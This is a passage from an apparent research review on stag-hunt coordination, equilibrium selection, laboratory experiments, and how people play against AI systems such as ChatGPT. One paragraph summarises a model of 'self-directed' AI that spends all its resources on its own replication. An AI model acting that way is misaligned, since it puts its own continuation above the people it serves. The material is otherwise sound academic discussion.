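These calculations fail if people can tell who is a machine, because each person then chooses separately how to play with machines and with people. Stag always yields 4 with a machine, so a person who knows this hunts Stag with machines. With another person, Stag is the better choice only if at least three quarters of people hunt Stag with people, however many machines there are. Everyone can therefore hunt Stag with machines while hunting Hare with other people, and it still takes mistakes by about three quarters of the people to move them from Hare to Stag with each other.

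People may still gain from recognising machines. If half the players are machines, people who hunt Stag with machines and Hare with each other earn 3.5 on average. They would earn 3 if they couldn't tell the difference and hunted Hare with everyone, and 4 if everyone hunted Stag. Disclosure can therefore benefit users immediately while removing an influence that might have changed how they treat each other.

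People may carry habits over between human and AI partners, which would restore some of the AI systems' influence. However, *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) found that people used different strategies with a known AI than with a person, and telling people that their partner is an AI can itself reduce cooperation.

### How long the long run is

Stochastic stability describes where a population spends its time in the long run, which may be far too late to matter. If 100 people play Stag and each errs 1% of the time, 25 of them err in the same round about once in 10²⁷ rounds. At one round per second, the expected wait is about two billion times the age of the universe. *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison, 1993) concluded that history largely determines what large populations do when everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. For a widely used AI system, the habits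 of its first users could matter much more than which equilibrium is stochastically stable.

Change can be much faster when people interact only with a few neighbours, the other case Ellison studied. For example, the 100 hunters could sit around a table, each playing with the person on either side. If everyone hunts Stag and two neighbours switch to Hare by mistake, each has one Hare neighbour. Stag would give them 2 on average, less than Hare, so they stay with Hare. The people next to them then switch for the same reason. Hare spreads by one seat in each direction per round and takes over the table in 49 rounds. With a 1% error rate, two neighbours err together about once in 100 rounds. Two neighbours who hunt Stag by mistake in a Hare population return to Hare in the next round, because each has only one Stag neighbour.

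The outcome therefore also depends on where the machines sit. Fifty Stag machines in alternate seats would make every person hunt Stag, because each person would have a machine on either side, but fifty sitting together would influence only the people next to the two ends of their row.

The outcome also depends on how people learn. In Robson and Vega-Redondo's *Efficient equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching* (1996), players copy whichever option earned more on average, rather than working out which option should earn more. Suppose two members of a Hare population hunt Stag by mistake and happen to meet. They earn 4 while everyone else earns 3, so everyone copies them. In a population of 20 with a 1% error rate, such a meeting happens about once in 1,200 rounds. Leaving Stag takes about five mistakes, so Stag, the payoff-dominant equilibrium, prevails in the long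 run. A developer that shows users what successful joint projects earned may encourage this kind of learning, though users would also have to see the failures for the averages to be accurate.

### Why people make mistakes

In *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, Bergin and Lipman (1996) questioned the assumption that people err equally often in every situation. If mistakes are experiments, people who already earn the highest possible payoff have little reason to experiment, while people in a worse equilibrium may be looking for something better.

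In their example, the population leaves the better equilibrium if 40% of people make mistakes, and leaves the worse one if 60% do. If people err equally often in both, the long run therefore favours the worse one. If they err with probability ε in the worse equilibrium and ε^a in the better one, the long run favours the better one when a is above 3/2. For the hunters, a must be above 3. If people hunting Hare experiment 10% of the time, people hunting Stag would have to do so less than about 0.1% of the time. Halving the error rate at Stag would not change the long-run prediction as mistakes become rare.

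Bergin and Lipman proved that a suitable choice of error rates can favour any outcome that would last without mistakes. So a long-run prediction needs an explanation of what causes people to err, and a developer may have some influence over those causes. The developer could make joint projects easy to try for users who normally work alone, and avoid experimenting on users who already rely on its agent.

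### Models of mixed populations

In *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (2023), simulated people play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma alongside either Samaritan AI, which helps everyone, or Discriminatory AI, which helps only cooperators. Samaritan AI produces more cooperation when people respond weakly to differences in payoff, but Discriminatory AI produces more when they respond strongly. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) reports a similar advantage for discriminating AI when people respond strongly to payoffs in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other accepts or rejects it.

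The advantage may not carry over to the stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, a defector gains from a partner's cooperation, so withholding cooperation punishes the defector. In Skyrms's stag hunt, a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the partner does. A machine that refuses to hunt Stag with known hare hunters therefore doesn't reduce their payoff while they keep hunting Hare, but it makes their first attempt at Stag more likely to fail.

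An AI that copies its partner can change the incentives of the game. *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (2024) simulates 1,024 players who decide whether to contribute to a shared pot. According to the review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), agents that mimic players lower the threshold for cooperation. Mimicry could do this by raising the return on contributing. In a group of five whose contributions are multiplied by r and shared equally, a player who contributes 1 gets back r/5, so the player gains only if r is above 5. If one of the other four copies the player, the player gets back 2r/5 and gains if r is above 2.5.

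A single machine might be enough to change how a population behaves if it affects people's reputations. Pires and Santos (2025) modelled a population in which people judge each other privately and decide whom to help. Limited contact with one artificial agent that never changed its strategy led more people to accept that refusing to help someone can be justified, which increased cooperation.

People and AI systems may also weigh risks differently. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) models AI agents as maximising their average payoff and people as following prospect theory, in which losses count for more than equal gains (2.25 times as much, on a typical estimate). If a hunter thinks of the certain hare as already hers, coming home with nothing is a loss of 3 and sharing a stag is a gain of 1. Using the paper's typical values for how people perceive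 gains and losses, and assuming she doesn't distort probabilities, she needs to be about 86% sure of her partner rather than 75%.

This difference can divide a population. Suppose 80% of players are machines that hunt Stag if they are at least 75% sure their partner will, and the rest are people who need to be 86% sure. If the machines hunt Stag and the people hunt Hare, neither group has a reason to change. The machines earn 3.2 on average and the people earn 3, although they would all earn 4 if everyone hunted Stag. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026) analyses such polarised equilibria and gives conditions under which a polarised equilibrium is the only long-run outcome, even though all the players agree on which outcome is best.

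In Lo and Zhao's *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), the number of AI systems also depends on how people respond to them. An aligned AI uses some of its resources to help people, while a self-directed one uses everything for its own replication. Help that benefits all of humanity gives aligned systems no advantage over their competitors. But copies of a model tend to fail together, and aligned systems can gain an advantage if people then choose to restore the models that helped them. This works only if people can tell which models helped them and models cannot easily restore themselves.

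Checking which models have helped takes effort, and everyone shares the benefits, so people may leave it to others. Lo and Zhao found that even when those who check gain something extra, checking survives only if enough people already do it, so people face a coordination problem of their own. Being able to recognise machines allows helpful AI to survive here, whereas in the hunters' game it removes the machines' influence on how people treat each other.

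### Slow learners

Two players who learn by trial and error can also get stuck at Hare. In *Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026), two simulated players start equally likely to choose Stag or Hare and don't know the payoffs. After each round, a player becomes more likely to repeat its choice. The size of the increase depends on what that choice has earned so far and how fast the player learns. Hare always earns something, but Stag earns nothing unless both players choose it, which at first happens only a quarter of the time. A fast learner may therefore commit to Hare before discovering what Stag can earn.

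When a share of the stag was worth four times as much as a hare, the fastest learners ended up at Stag about 50% of the time and slow learners about 90% of the time. Having just one slow learner in the pair generally made Stag more likely. Mistakes also helped fast learners reach Stag, because they tried it more often. This effect was strongest when they took the opposite of their intended action 20–30% of the time, but too many mistakes left them unable to learn.

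These payoffs favor Stag more than Skyrms's do. A stag share is worth four hares, so Stag is the better choice if the partner is more than 25% likely to choose it. This makes Stag both risk-dominant and payoff-dominant. The simulation therefore shows that slow learning can help players find a good option they don't know about, but not that it can overcome risk dominance.

The same work compares the simulation with 45 pairs of people who played 5,186 rounds with the same four-to-one payoffs. Both players reached Stag in 56% of rounds and Hare in 27%, and they split up in the rest. The people could watch each other move towards a prize before committing, while the simulated players chose without seeing each other's moves. The experiment also did not vary how fast people learned, so it cannot show whether slower learners do better.

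## Laboratory evidence on which equilibrium people reach

In the stag hunt, payoff dominance selects Stag, risk dominance selects Hare, and in most models of learning the outcome depends on where the population starts. Economists have tested these predictions by having people, mostly students, play coordination games for small amounts of money.

### Large groups and pairs

In the best-known of these experiments, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had groups of 14 to 16 students play a stag hunt with many hunters. Each student chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. A student's payoff rose by 20 cents for each step in the group's lowest effort and fell by 10 cents for each step in their own. The payoffs for three of the seven efforts, in dollars, were:

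| Own effort | Group's lowest is 7 | Group's lowest is 4 | Group's lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 4 | – | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | 0.70 |

The game has seven pure equilibria, one for each effort level that everyone might choose. Everyone prefers the equilibrium at 7, but a single cautious player can prevent the group from reaching it.

The groups began with widely varying efforts, but *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) reports that 72% of the students reached the lowest effort, 1, within ten rounds. When the experimenters then made effort free, 96% reached effort 7 by the fifth round, so the students understood the game. When effort became costly again, 84% reached effort 1 within five rounds.

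Some of the same students then played in pairs, with the same payoffs. Of those who kept the same partner, 90% reached effort 7 within seven rounds, but efforts showed no clear trend among those whose partners changed each round.

Group size matters because high effort pays only if everyone makes it. Suppose each player chooses an effort of either 7 or 1. A player who chooses 7 instead of 1 earns 60 cents more if all the others choose 7 and 60 cents less if anyone chooses 1, so choosing 7 is worthwhile if the chance that all the others do so is above one half. In a pair, the partner must be more than 50% likely to choose 7. In a group of 16 whose members decide independently, each of the other 15 must be more than about 95% likely to do so.

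Payoff dominance predicts effort 7 for every group size, so it cannot explain the difference. The calculation for pairs gives an exact tie, which fits the drift among people with changing partners but not the success of fixed pairs. A player with a fixed partner has an extra reason to choose high effort, because doing so at a loss in one round may persuade the partner to choose it later. Clark and Sefton found signs of this in a two-person stag hunt described in *When and Why?*, Devetag and Ortmann's (2006) survey of coordination experiments. In the first round, before players knew anything about their partners, 60% of those with a fixed partner chose the risky option, compared with 30% of those whose partners would change.

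Players also seem to start out more hopeful than they end up. In *Comparing Models of Strategic Thinking*, Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Iriberri (2008) found that payoff dominance fitted first-round choices in van Huyck and colleagues' games better than risk dominance did. The theory that best fits people's first choices can therefore be a poor guide to the equilibrium they eventually reach.

A group's first-round choices can also determine which equilibrium it reaches. In a companion experiment published in 1991, van Huyck and colleagues had groups of nine play a similar game in which payoffs depended on the group's median effort, so one low choice no longer hurt everyone. With three minor exceptions, every group settled within ten rounds on the equilibrium set by its first median. This fits the learning models, but neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance can predict it, because each selects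 the same equilibrium whatever happened in round one.

### How sure people need to be

Early results from the two-person stag hunt seemed to favour risk dominance. In *Communication in coordination games* (1992), Russell Cooper and colleagues offered each player 1,000 points if both chose Stag, and 800 points to anyone who chose Hare. Stag was therefore the better choice only for a player at least 80% sure that the other would choose it too. Players changed partners every round. In a version where they could not communicate, no pair reached the Stag equilibrium in the last 11 of 22 rounds, as Charness (2000) reports in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*.

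Other experiments gave more varied results. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled eight of them, with 970 participants and 18 sets of payoffs. Participants could not send messages, and their partners changed. By the eighth round, most people chose Stag in the two versions where it was risk-dominant. In the other versions, the share choosing Stag ranged from 0% in some sessions to 100% in others.

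In most of the pooled games, Stag was the better choice only for players who were at least 67% to 80% sure their partner would choose it too, so Dal Bó and colleagues ran a new experiment with a wider range of thresholds. Students at Brown University played 16 stag hunts at once for 15 rounds, with a new partner each round. Two Stag players always got 90 points each and two Hare players always got 60, while the payoffs for a mismatch varied by game. The table below shows seven of the games. Its first column gives the minimum probability of the partner choosing Stag that makes Stag the better choice, so a lower number means a wider basin of attraction for Stag.

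| Chance of Stag needed | Points for hunting Stag alone | Chose Stag in round 1 | Chose Stag in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 40 | 84% | 97% |
| 43% | 10 | 63% | 57% |
| 44% | 40 | 73% | 84% |
| 47% | 20 | 59% | 40% |
| 67% | 10 | 44% | 10% |
| 80% | 40 | 60% | 50% |
| 91% | 10 | 40% | 9% |

More people generally chose Stag when they needed less confidence in their partner, and the effect grew with experience. But more people chose Stag in the game that requires 80% confidence than in the one that requires 47%, so risk dominance alone doesn't explain their choices. If it did, nearly everyone would choose Stag in games that require less than 50% confidence, and hardly anyone would in games that require more.

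The payoff for hunting Stag alone seems to matter beyond its effect on the threshold. In the two games with thresholds of 43% and 44%, 57% of people chose Stag in the last round when a lone Stag player got 10 points, and 84% did when a lone Stag player got 40. Ordinary risk aversion probably doesn't explain this difference. In some sessions, points were chances of winning a fixed $35 prize, a method meant to make people indifferent to risk, and by the last round those sessions did not differ significantly from the rest.

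The threshold also poorly predicts what a single group will do. In the game with a 43% threshold, one session ended with more than 90% choosing Stag, while another fell below 20%.

Choices also depended on whether students played a game by itself or with other games. In one game, Stag was the better choice only if the other player was more than 62% likely to choose it. When students played this game along with 15 others, only 20% chose Stag in the last round. When different students played only this game, the share choosing Stag rose to a high level with experience. The payoffs were identical, so no theory based only on payoffs can explain the difference.

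Playing many games can also have the opposite effect. Devetag and Ortmann describe an experiment by Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio in which people played 75 stag hunts in a row. The value of the safe option changed each time, and the experimenters scrambled the labels so that players could not just repeat their last choice. In the last ten rounds, about 90% of choices were Stag even when Hare was risk-dominant. Perhaps players who could not rely on habit looked for a general rule, and "go for the best outcome" was easy to find.

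### The cost of a wrong choice

Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001) tested whether anything about the payoffs matters besides the threshold. They used three stag hunts in which Stag was worth choosing only if the partner was at least 80% likely to choose it. Two Stag players got 45 each in all three games, but two Hare players got 40, 20 or 12 each, and the payoff for choosing Hare against a Stag player also varied. A wrong choice therefore lost more points in some games than in others. For example, if a player thinks the partner is 60% likely to choose Stag, Stag earns an average of 10, 5 or 3 points less than Hare.

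Risk dominance makes the same prediction for all three games, but the 192 participants behaved differently across them. Over 75 rounds, they converged faster when mistakes cost more, and Devetag and Ortmann report that first choices also differed. This fits learning models in which people make costly mistakes less often. However, Clark, Kay and Sefton found no difference in outcomes over ten rounds between two games that differed in a similar way.

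Ross, Cooper and colleagues (1987), in *Selection Criteria in Coordination Games*, added a cooperative option that always paid its chooser less than some other option would. Nobody should have chosen it, and it was part of neither equilibrium, but changing the payoffs linked to it changed which equilibrium people reached.

To see how this could happen, suppose Skyrms's hunters have a third option that always pays less than hunting Hare, but gives a partner who hunts Stag 10 points. If a hunter thinks there is a 20% chance that her partner will choose it, that chance alone makes Stag worth 2 points to her on average. For Stag to be worth choosing, she then needs only a 31% chance that her partner hunts Stag in the remaining cases, rather than 75%. Ross and colleagues explained their results similarly. Players seemed to begin by allowing for the possibility that their partner would cooperate,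 even against the partner's own interest.

### What messages change

In the later rounds of Cooper and colleagues' stag hunt, pairs who could not communicate reached the Stag equilibrium 0% of the time. This rose to 53% when one player could announce a choice and 90% when both could.

In that game, a player who chose Hare earned 800 whatever the other player did, so nobody gained by falsely promising to choose Stag. Aumann's argument concerns games in which a player who chooses Hare earns more if the partner chooses Stag. Charness tested the argument on students in Barcelona, using three such games with one-way written messages. Of the senders, 95% announced Stag, and both players then chose Stag in 282 of 315 cases (90%). Without messages, both players chose Stag only 13% to 21% of the time, depending on the game.

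Charness also had students play a prisoner's dilemma with the same kind of message, to test whether they simply felt bound by what they had written. They did not, since senders promised to cooperate in 71 of 90 cases, but both players cooperated in only one of those 71. In the stag hunt, by contrast, senders gained by keeping the promise if the other player believed it. Messages helped much less when stag hunt players had to choose their move before writing, which is the order in which Aumann's argument is strongest, according to Farrell.

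Clark and colleagues got a less encouraging result when both players sent messages. In a game of Aumann's type, people announced Stag 81% of the time but chose it only 42% of the time, compared with 19% without messages. In Cooper and colleagues' game, they found that 77% of choices were Stag.

In both this game and the riskiest of Charness's three, hunting Stag is the better choice only if a player is at least 87.5% sure that the other will do the same. That threshold cannot explain the different results, but the incentive to mislead might. In Clark and colleagues' game, a Hare player who persuaded the partner to hunt Stag gained 200 points, out of a top payoff of 1,000. In Charness's game, the gain was 10 points out of 90. The experiments also differed in who could send messages, so this comparison cannot show that the incentive caused the difference.

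### Getting out of a bad equilibrium

In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006), Weber tried to prevent the collapse that large groups suffer in the minimum-effort game. He started with pairs, which usually coordinate well, and slowly added people until the group had 12 members. Several of these groups sustained high effort at sizes where groups that started large failed. Devetag and Ortmann emphasise that newcomers had to know the group's history. Newcomers who know only that the group is large have the usual reasons for caution, but seeing it succeed also leads them to expect that the others will count on that success.

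Brandts and Cooper (2006), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, studied whether groups stuck at low effort could recover. Groups of four played a game in which a bonus depended on the lowest effort any member chose. The bonus was small at first, and most groups ended up at low effort. Raising it helped many of them recover, and a small rise worked as well as a large one. When the experimenters later cut the bonus, effort hardly fell.

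Temporary incentives had no such lasting effect in van Huyck and colleagues' large groups, which returned to the lowest effort as soon as effort became costly again. Their groups were about four times as large, which may be enough to explain the difference. Or people may have learned little from seeing each other make an effort that cost nothing. Under a larger bonus, high effort was still risky, so choosing it showed a willingness to take the risk.

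The usual explanation for why groups stay stuck at low effort is precedent, meaning that people expect low effort because they have just seen it. The economist Al-Ubaydli pointed out that a group might instead contain cautious people who would return to the safe option whatever had happened before. But Brandts and Cooper's groups had the same members throughout, so cautious members alone cannot explain why effort stayed high after the bonus fell.

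Charging people to take part can also help groups reach better equilibria. Charness describes an experiment in which Van Huyck and colleagues auctioned the right to play the median game. The groups then moved towards the best equilibrium, which groups without an auction had never done. The auction may have attracted optimists, which would make this result less informative. Cachon and Camerer avoided that problem by changing the payoffs so that players could make a profit only if the group's median was high. Groups moved to better equilibria if everyone knew about the change, but not if each player knew only about their own payoffs. Players could use loss avoidance to predict the others' choices only when they knew that the others faced the loss too.

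Devetag and Ortmann concluded from results like these that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. They argued that the features that help people coordinate, such as talking and meeting repeatedly, also make experiments more realistic. But they acknowledged that experimenters had rarely checked their games against real situations. Their survey shows that many remedies can work, but it is weaker evidence that most groups outside the laboratory already have one.

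### How people use labels

When payoffs give no guidance, people are good at finding something else to coordinate on. In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) asked one group to answer a list of questions however they liked. Another group answered the same questions but earned money for matching an unknown partner's answers.

People who were trying to match each other gave much more similar answers than people who answered freely. When asked for a number, 11% of those answering freely gave the most popular reply, 7, while 40% of those trying to match said 1. When asked for a colour, 39% of those answering freely chose the favourite, blue, while 59% of those trying to match said red.

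A simple version of level-k reasoning doesn't easily explain the switch from blue to red. If people work out what others would unthinkingly pick and choose the same, they should say blue. But they may have wrongly believed that red was more popular. The "guess" instruction, one of three that Bardsley and colleagues used, can detect such mistakes because it shows what people think others would pick.

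Suppose the options are three sunny islands and an inland city. If people guess that others would pick one of the islands, cognitive hierarchy theory predicts that they will choose that island when trying to match, while team reasoners may choose the city because it is the odd one out. Bardsley and colleagues ran two experiments, in Amsterdam and Nottingham, using the same three instructions. The results supported different theories, so a developer could not safely assume that all its users look for the odd one out.

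Payoffs affect which kind of reasoning people use. *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games* (Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden, 2017) studied games with three equilibria, two of which were interchangeable. A pair looking for a rule that both could follow would choose the third. People were more likely to reason this way if the third equilibrium also gave the players more equal payoffs than the others, and less likely if both players would earn more at the others. In the earlier example with three boxes worth 10 and one worth 9, people may therefore be reluctant to choose the 9, although it is the only box they can reliably agree on.

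### When one player gains more than the other

Schelling's respondents mostly said heads even when heads paid one player more than the other. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) tested such cases more carefully in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*. Players in each pair separately chose X or Y and earned money only if they matched. When both players got $5 for either match, 76% chose X, so randomly drawn pairs would match 64% of the time.

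The experimenters then made a match on X worth $5 to one player and $5.10 to the other, and reversed the prizes for Y. The expected matching rate fell to 38%, below the 50% expected if both players chose at random. Most players chose the option slightly better for their partner, so pairs often failed to match. When the larger prize was $6 or $10, most players chose the option better for themselves, and the matching rate was still only 46% or 47%.

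Level-k reasoning can account for both patterns. A player who expects the partner to go for the bigger prize will defer, and one who expects the partner to defer will go for the bigger prize. In both cases, ten cents was enough to make players think about the money rather than the labels, although it barely changed what they could earn.

Schelling's result may differ because his survey was informal, or because "heads" is a more obvious first option than "X". Either way, his success with unequal prizes looks more like a favourable case than a general rule.

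### Creating a focal point

A label is therefore most useful when everyone gains about equally from a match. A developer that wants users and its agent to store shared files in the same place could make this much more likely by naming one folder "Shared". If one choice is better for the user and another for the developer, a prominent label may not be enough to produce a match, even when the difference is small.

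Messages can help when players prefer different equilibria. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989) found in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* that messages significantly increased how often players reached an equilibrium. One-way messages worked best, unlike in the stag hunt, because two players who each announce their own favourite are no closer to agreeing. But one-way messages let the sender claim the larger prize. Players can also coordinate by following a third party's recommendation.

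In a stag hunt the players already agree on the best outcome, and a label doesn't reduce what a player loses by aiming for it alone. Reducing that loss can have a large effect. Two of Dal Bó and colleagues' games differed only in whether a lone Stag player got 10 points or 40. By the last round, 10% chose Stag in the 10-point game and 84% in the 40-point game. A developer could similarly compensate users when its agent abandons a shared plan, and would seldom have to pay if the agent is reliable.

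## One-shot experiments in which people face an AI

People who play a stag hunt with a stranger can guess what the stranger will do by asking what they would do themselves. They have less basis for guessing when the other player is an AI. One-shot experiments measure the beliefs and attitudes that people bring to a game with an AI. Those beliefs and attitudes may change over many rounds, so one round cannot show which equilibrium people would settle on.

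### ChatGPT as a stand-in

For *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) recruited an online sample of 3,552 people that roughly matched the British population in age, gender and education. In the study, 2,905 of them played five games in pairs, and the rest tried to tell ChatGPT's decisions from people's. ChatGPT could decide on behalf of one player in each pair, but that player kept the winnings, so anyone who took advantage of ChatGPT was taking money from a person.

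In most versions of the experiment, players gave one answer in case a person made the other decision and another in case ChatGPT did. The averages were:

| Game and choice | Person decides | ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt: cooperate | 76% | 70% |
| Coordination game: choose the most common answer | 69% | 60% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate | 56% | 49% |
| Trust game: send money to the other player | 74% | 62% |
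| Ultimatum game: amount offered out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |

People gave both answers side by side, which may have encouraged them to make the answers different. Still, the differences were all in the same direction, and people who had used ChatGPT before reacted much like those who had not.

In this stag hunt, two cooperators got 8 points each and two players who chose the safe option got 4 each. If one cooperated and the other played safe, the cooperator got 1 and the other player got 5. A player who thinks the partner will cooperate with probability p expects 1 + 7p from cooperating and 4 + p from playing safe, so cooperating is better if p is above one half. The cooperation rates of 70% and 76% are both well above that, so players who went on to respond to either rate would end up cooperating. In Skyrms's version, where the threshold is 75%, a drop from 76% to 70% could move a population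 from Stag to Hare, although people might not start at those rates when the payoffs are riskier.

Doubt about whether ChatGPT would cooperate may explain the drop. Participants rated AI as slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than people, at 2.08 compared with 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4. Greed cannot explain the drop, because a player who expects ChatGPT to cooperate earns 8 by cooperating and only 5 by playing safe.

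Their doubts were misplaced, since ChatGPT always cooperated in the stag hunt. With 70% of people cooperating, those facing ChatGPT would earn 7.1 points on average, and the users it played for would earn 5.9. Two people who each cooperated 76% of the time would earn about 5.9 as well, so nearly all the gain from ChatGPT's reliability went to the person facing it. Users delegated fewer decisions to ChatGPT in the stag hunt than in any other game, so they may have doubted it too.

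Results were worse in the coordination game, where players chose one of five planets and got 5 points each if they matched and 2 each if they did not. Most people chose Earth, but ChatGPT rarely did, even though its prompt told it to pretend to be a person. Pairs earned significantly less when ChatGPT was involved, mostly because of ChatGPT's choices and only partly because people chose Earth less often. If ChatGPT had always chosen Earth, people would have matched it 60% of the time, while two people who each choose Earth 69% of the time match at most 57% of the time. A developer could therefore have turned the loss into a gain by making the model choose Earth, without changing anyone's opinion of AI.

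The researchers used the 30 January 2023 version of ChatGPT, which is far weaker than current models, so its choice of planet is poor evidence of what a model would choose now. People's reactions may also have changed, since fewer than half of the participants had ever used ChatGPT.

### Personalised and hidden AI

Dvorak and colleagues tested whether people treat an AI more like the person it represents if it shares that person's preferences. They asked half of the players seven questions, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, and added the answers to ChatGPT's prompt. Players thought the personalised model represented the other person somewhat better, but they treated it no differently. Their choices scored 0.66 with personalisation and 0.65 without it on an index that combines all five games, where higher scores mean choices that tend to raise payoffs. The questions covered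 general traits, so the answers gave a partner little reason to expect the AI to make a particular choice in a stag hunt or pick a particular planet.

In other versions, players could delegate to ChatGPT secretly. They did so for 41% of decisions, compared with 38% when the other player would know. Players who could not tell whether a person or ChatGPT had made the other player's decision scored 0.71 on the index, about the same as the 0.69 scored by players who knew a person had made it. If they had allowed for a 41% chance of facing ChatGPT, their score would have been about 0.67. They expected others to delegate, but they seem to have treated an unknown partner as a person.

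### When others may be taking an AI's advice

In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) found that the mere possibility that others are using AI can lower cooperation and coordination. In April 2026 they ran an online experiment with 241 people from the University of Bonn's participant pool. Their main comparison covers 161 participants who were not allowed to use AI. About half knew that no one in their group of four was allowed to use it, while the others knew that some members might be using it.

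The groups played a weakest-link game, which works like van Huyck and colleagues' minimum-effort game. Each of the four members divided 20 hours between a private project and a shared one. Members earned 1 coin for each hour they spent on their private project and 1.6 coins for each hour of the group's lowest contribution to the shared project. Everyone does best if all four put 20 hours into the shared project.

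When others might be using AI, the average contribution fell 18%, from 12.62 hours to 10.4. Atella-Suri and Kube had predicted a rise because they thought people would expect AI to help others recognise the best equilibrium. They also ran a public goods game, in which players who care only about money should contribute nothing. Contributions in that game fell 22%, from 9.53 tokens to 7.39.

Participants also stated how many hours they would contribute for each possible lowest contribution by the others. Their answers were almost identical whether or not others might be using AI, so they remained about as willing to match high effort. But the contribution they expected from others fell from 11.38 hours to 9.41 when others might be using AI. In a repeated game, a group with these lower expectations could start closer to a poor equilibrium even though nobody's preferences had changed.

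The size of the effect is uncertain. Judging from the published averages and their spread, chance alone would produce differences this large in about one of every 15 to 20 such experiments. Everyone played the public goods game first, so suspicion of selfish AI users in that game may have carried over to the weakest-link game.

The result conflicts with Dvorak and colleagues' finding that people treated an unknown partner as a person. The payoffs may explain part of the difference. In the Bonn game, choosing 20 hours instead of none gains 12 coins if the other three all choose 20, and loses 20 coins if any of them chooses none. Choosing 20 is worthwhile only if the chance that all three others do so is at least 62.5%, or about 85% for each if they decide independently. In Dvorak and colleagues' stag hunt, the partner had to be only 50% likely to cooperate, so a small doubt mattered less.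 Fairness may also have mattered, because the Bonn participants could not use a tool that others might have had, while all of Dvorak and colleagues' players had a turn with ChatGPT's support.

Some doubt about AI users was reasonable, because a person who knows only that others are using "AI" cannot tell which model they are using, and models can give different advice. Atella-Suri and Kube asked two models for advice on the weakest-link game 100 times each. Gemini 3 Fast recommended 20 hours in 95 cases, while ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended 20 hours in only 11 and zero hours in 81. If the other three members all followed Gemini's advice, they would all choose 20 hours about 86% of the time, which is enough to make high effort worthwhile. If one of them followed ChatGPT's advice instead, all three would choose 20 hours only about 10% of the time.

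### Expecting machines to be rational

People sometimes expect more sophisticated reasoning from an AI than from a person. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a guessing game in groups of three. Each player chose a whole number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to two thirds of the group's average won £3. A player who expects the others to choose 50 should guess lower. If the others reason the same way, the best guess is lower still, and so on down to 0, the only equilibrium. The game therefore tests what people believe about their opponents' reasoning, not how they select between equilibria.

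The students guessed 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude, Anthropic's model. The share who chose 0 rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. Of the 11 who chose 0 against the models, six said the models would reach 0 by reasoning. Four expected the models to cooperate by choosing the same number, so that everyone would share the prize.

Both models actually chose 50. The students' mistake did not hurt their results, because any guess below 50 wins against two opponents who choose 50. In a coordination game, a similar mistake about what a model will choose could leave both sides with no payoff.

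The students always played against each other before facing the models, so they may have guessed lower against the models partly because they had learned more about the game. In three sessions, they had already played several similar games before the game against people used in the comparison. The average difference in those sessions was 4.1 points rather than 6, and it was not statistically significant. The students still chose 0 about three times as often against the models as against people, but that difference was also inconclusive.

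A reputation for rationality helps people predict a machine's choice when a game has one equilibrium. It helps less in a stag hunt or a weakest-link game, because users who heard a model advertised as highly intelligent still would not know which equilibrium the model expects them to play.

### Trusting a machine and taking advantage of it

A person may cooperate less with an AI because they expect it not to cooperate, or because they don't mind exploiting it. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) separated these reasons with a one-shot trust game in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*. The first player could end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player could then choose 70 points each, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing.

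In the United States, 78% of first players trusted an AI and 74% trusted a person. But among American second players whose partner had trusted them, 75% chose the equal split with a person and only 34% with an AI. They knew that the AI had cooperated, so doubt about its choice cannot explain the difference. In Japan, 66% chose the equal split with a person and 56% with an AI, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Japanese players who exploited an AI also reported more guilt than Americans who did (2.5 versus 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6).

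The American data came from *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021), which found that people cooperated less with an AI only when this served their own interests. That does not fit Dvorak and colleagues' stag hunt, where people cooperated less even though exploiting a cooperative partner earned them less than cooperating. The way researchers described the AI may explain the difference. Karpus and colleagues told participants that the AI was being developed to be sensitive to the outcomes of its decisions, much as people are. They also made it cooperate as often as people had in the same position. Dvorak and colleagues' players knew they were playing with ChatGPT and had to form their own view of how it would play.

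People's expectations therefore vary with the game and with what they know about the machine. According to *The art of compensation*, a review of more than 90 experiments with computer players concluded that people behave more rationally or selfishly towards them. The remedy depends on why people behave this way, which their behaviour alone doesn't reveal. Better information can help a user who wrongly expects an AI to abandon a joint plan, but it could make things worse if the user is looking for an AI to exploit.

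### Fair, selfish and cooperative agents

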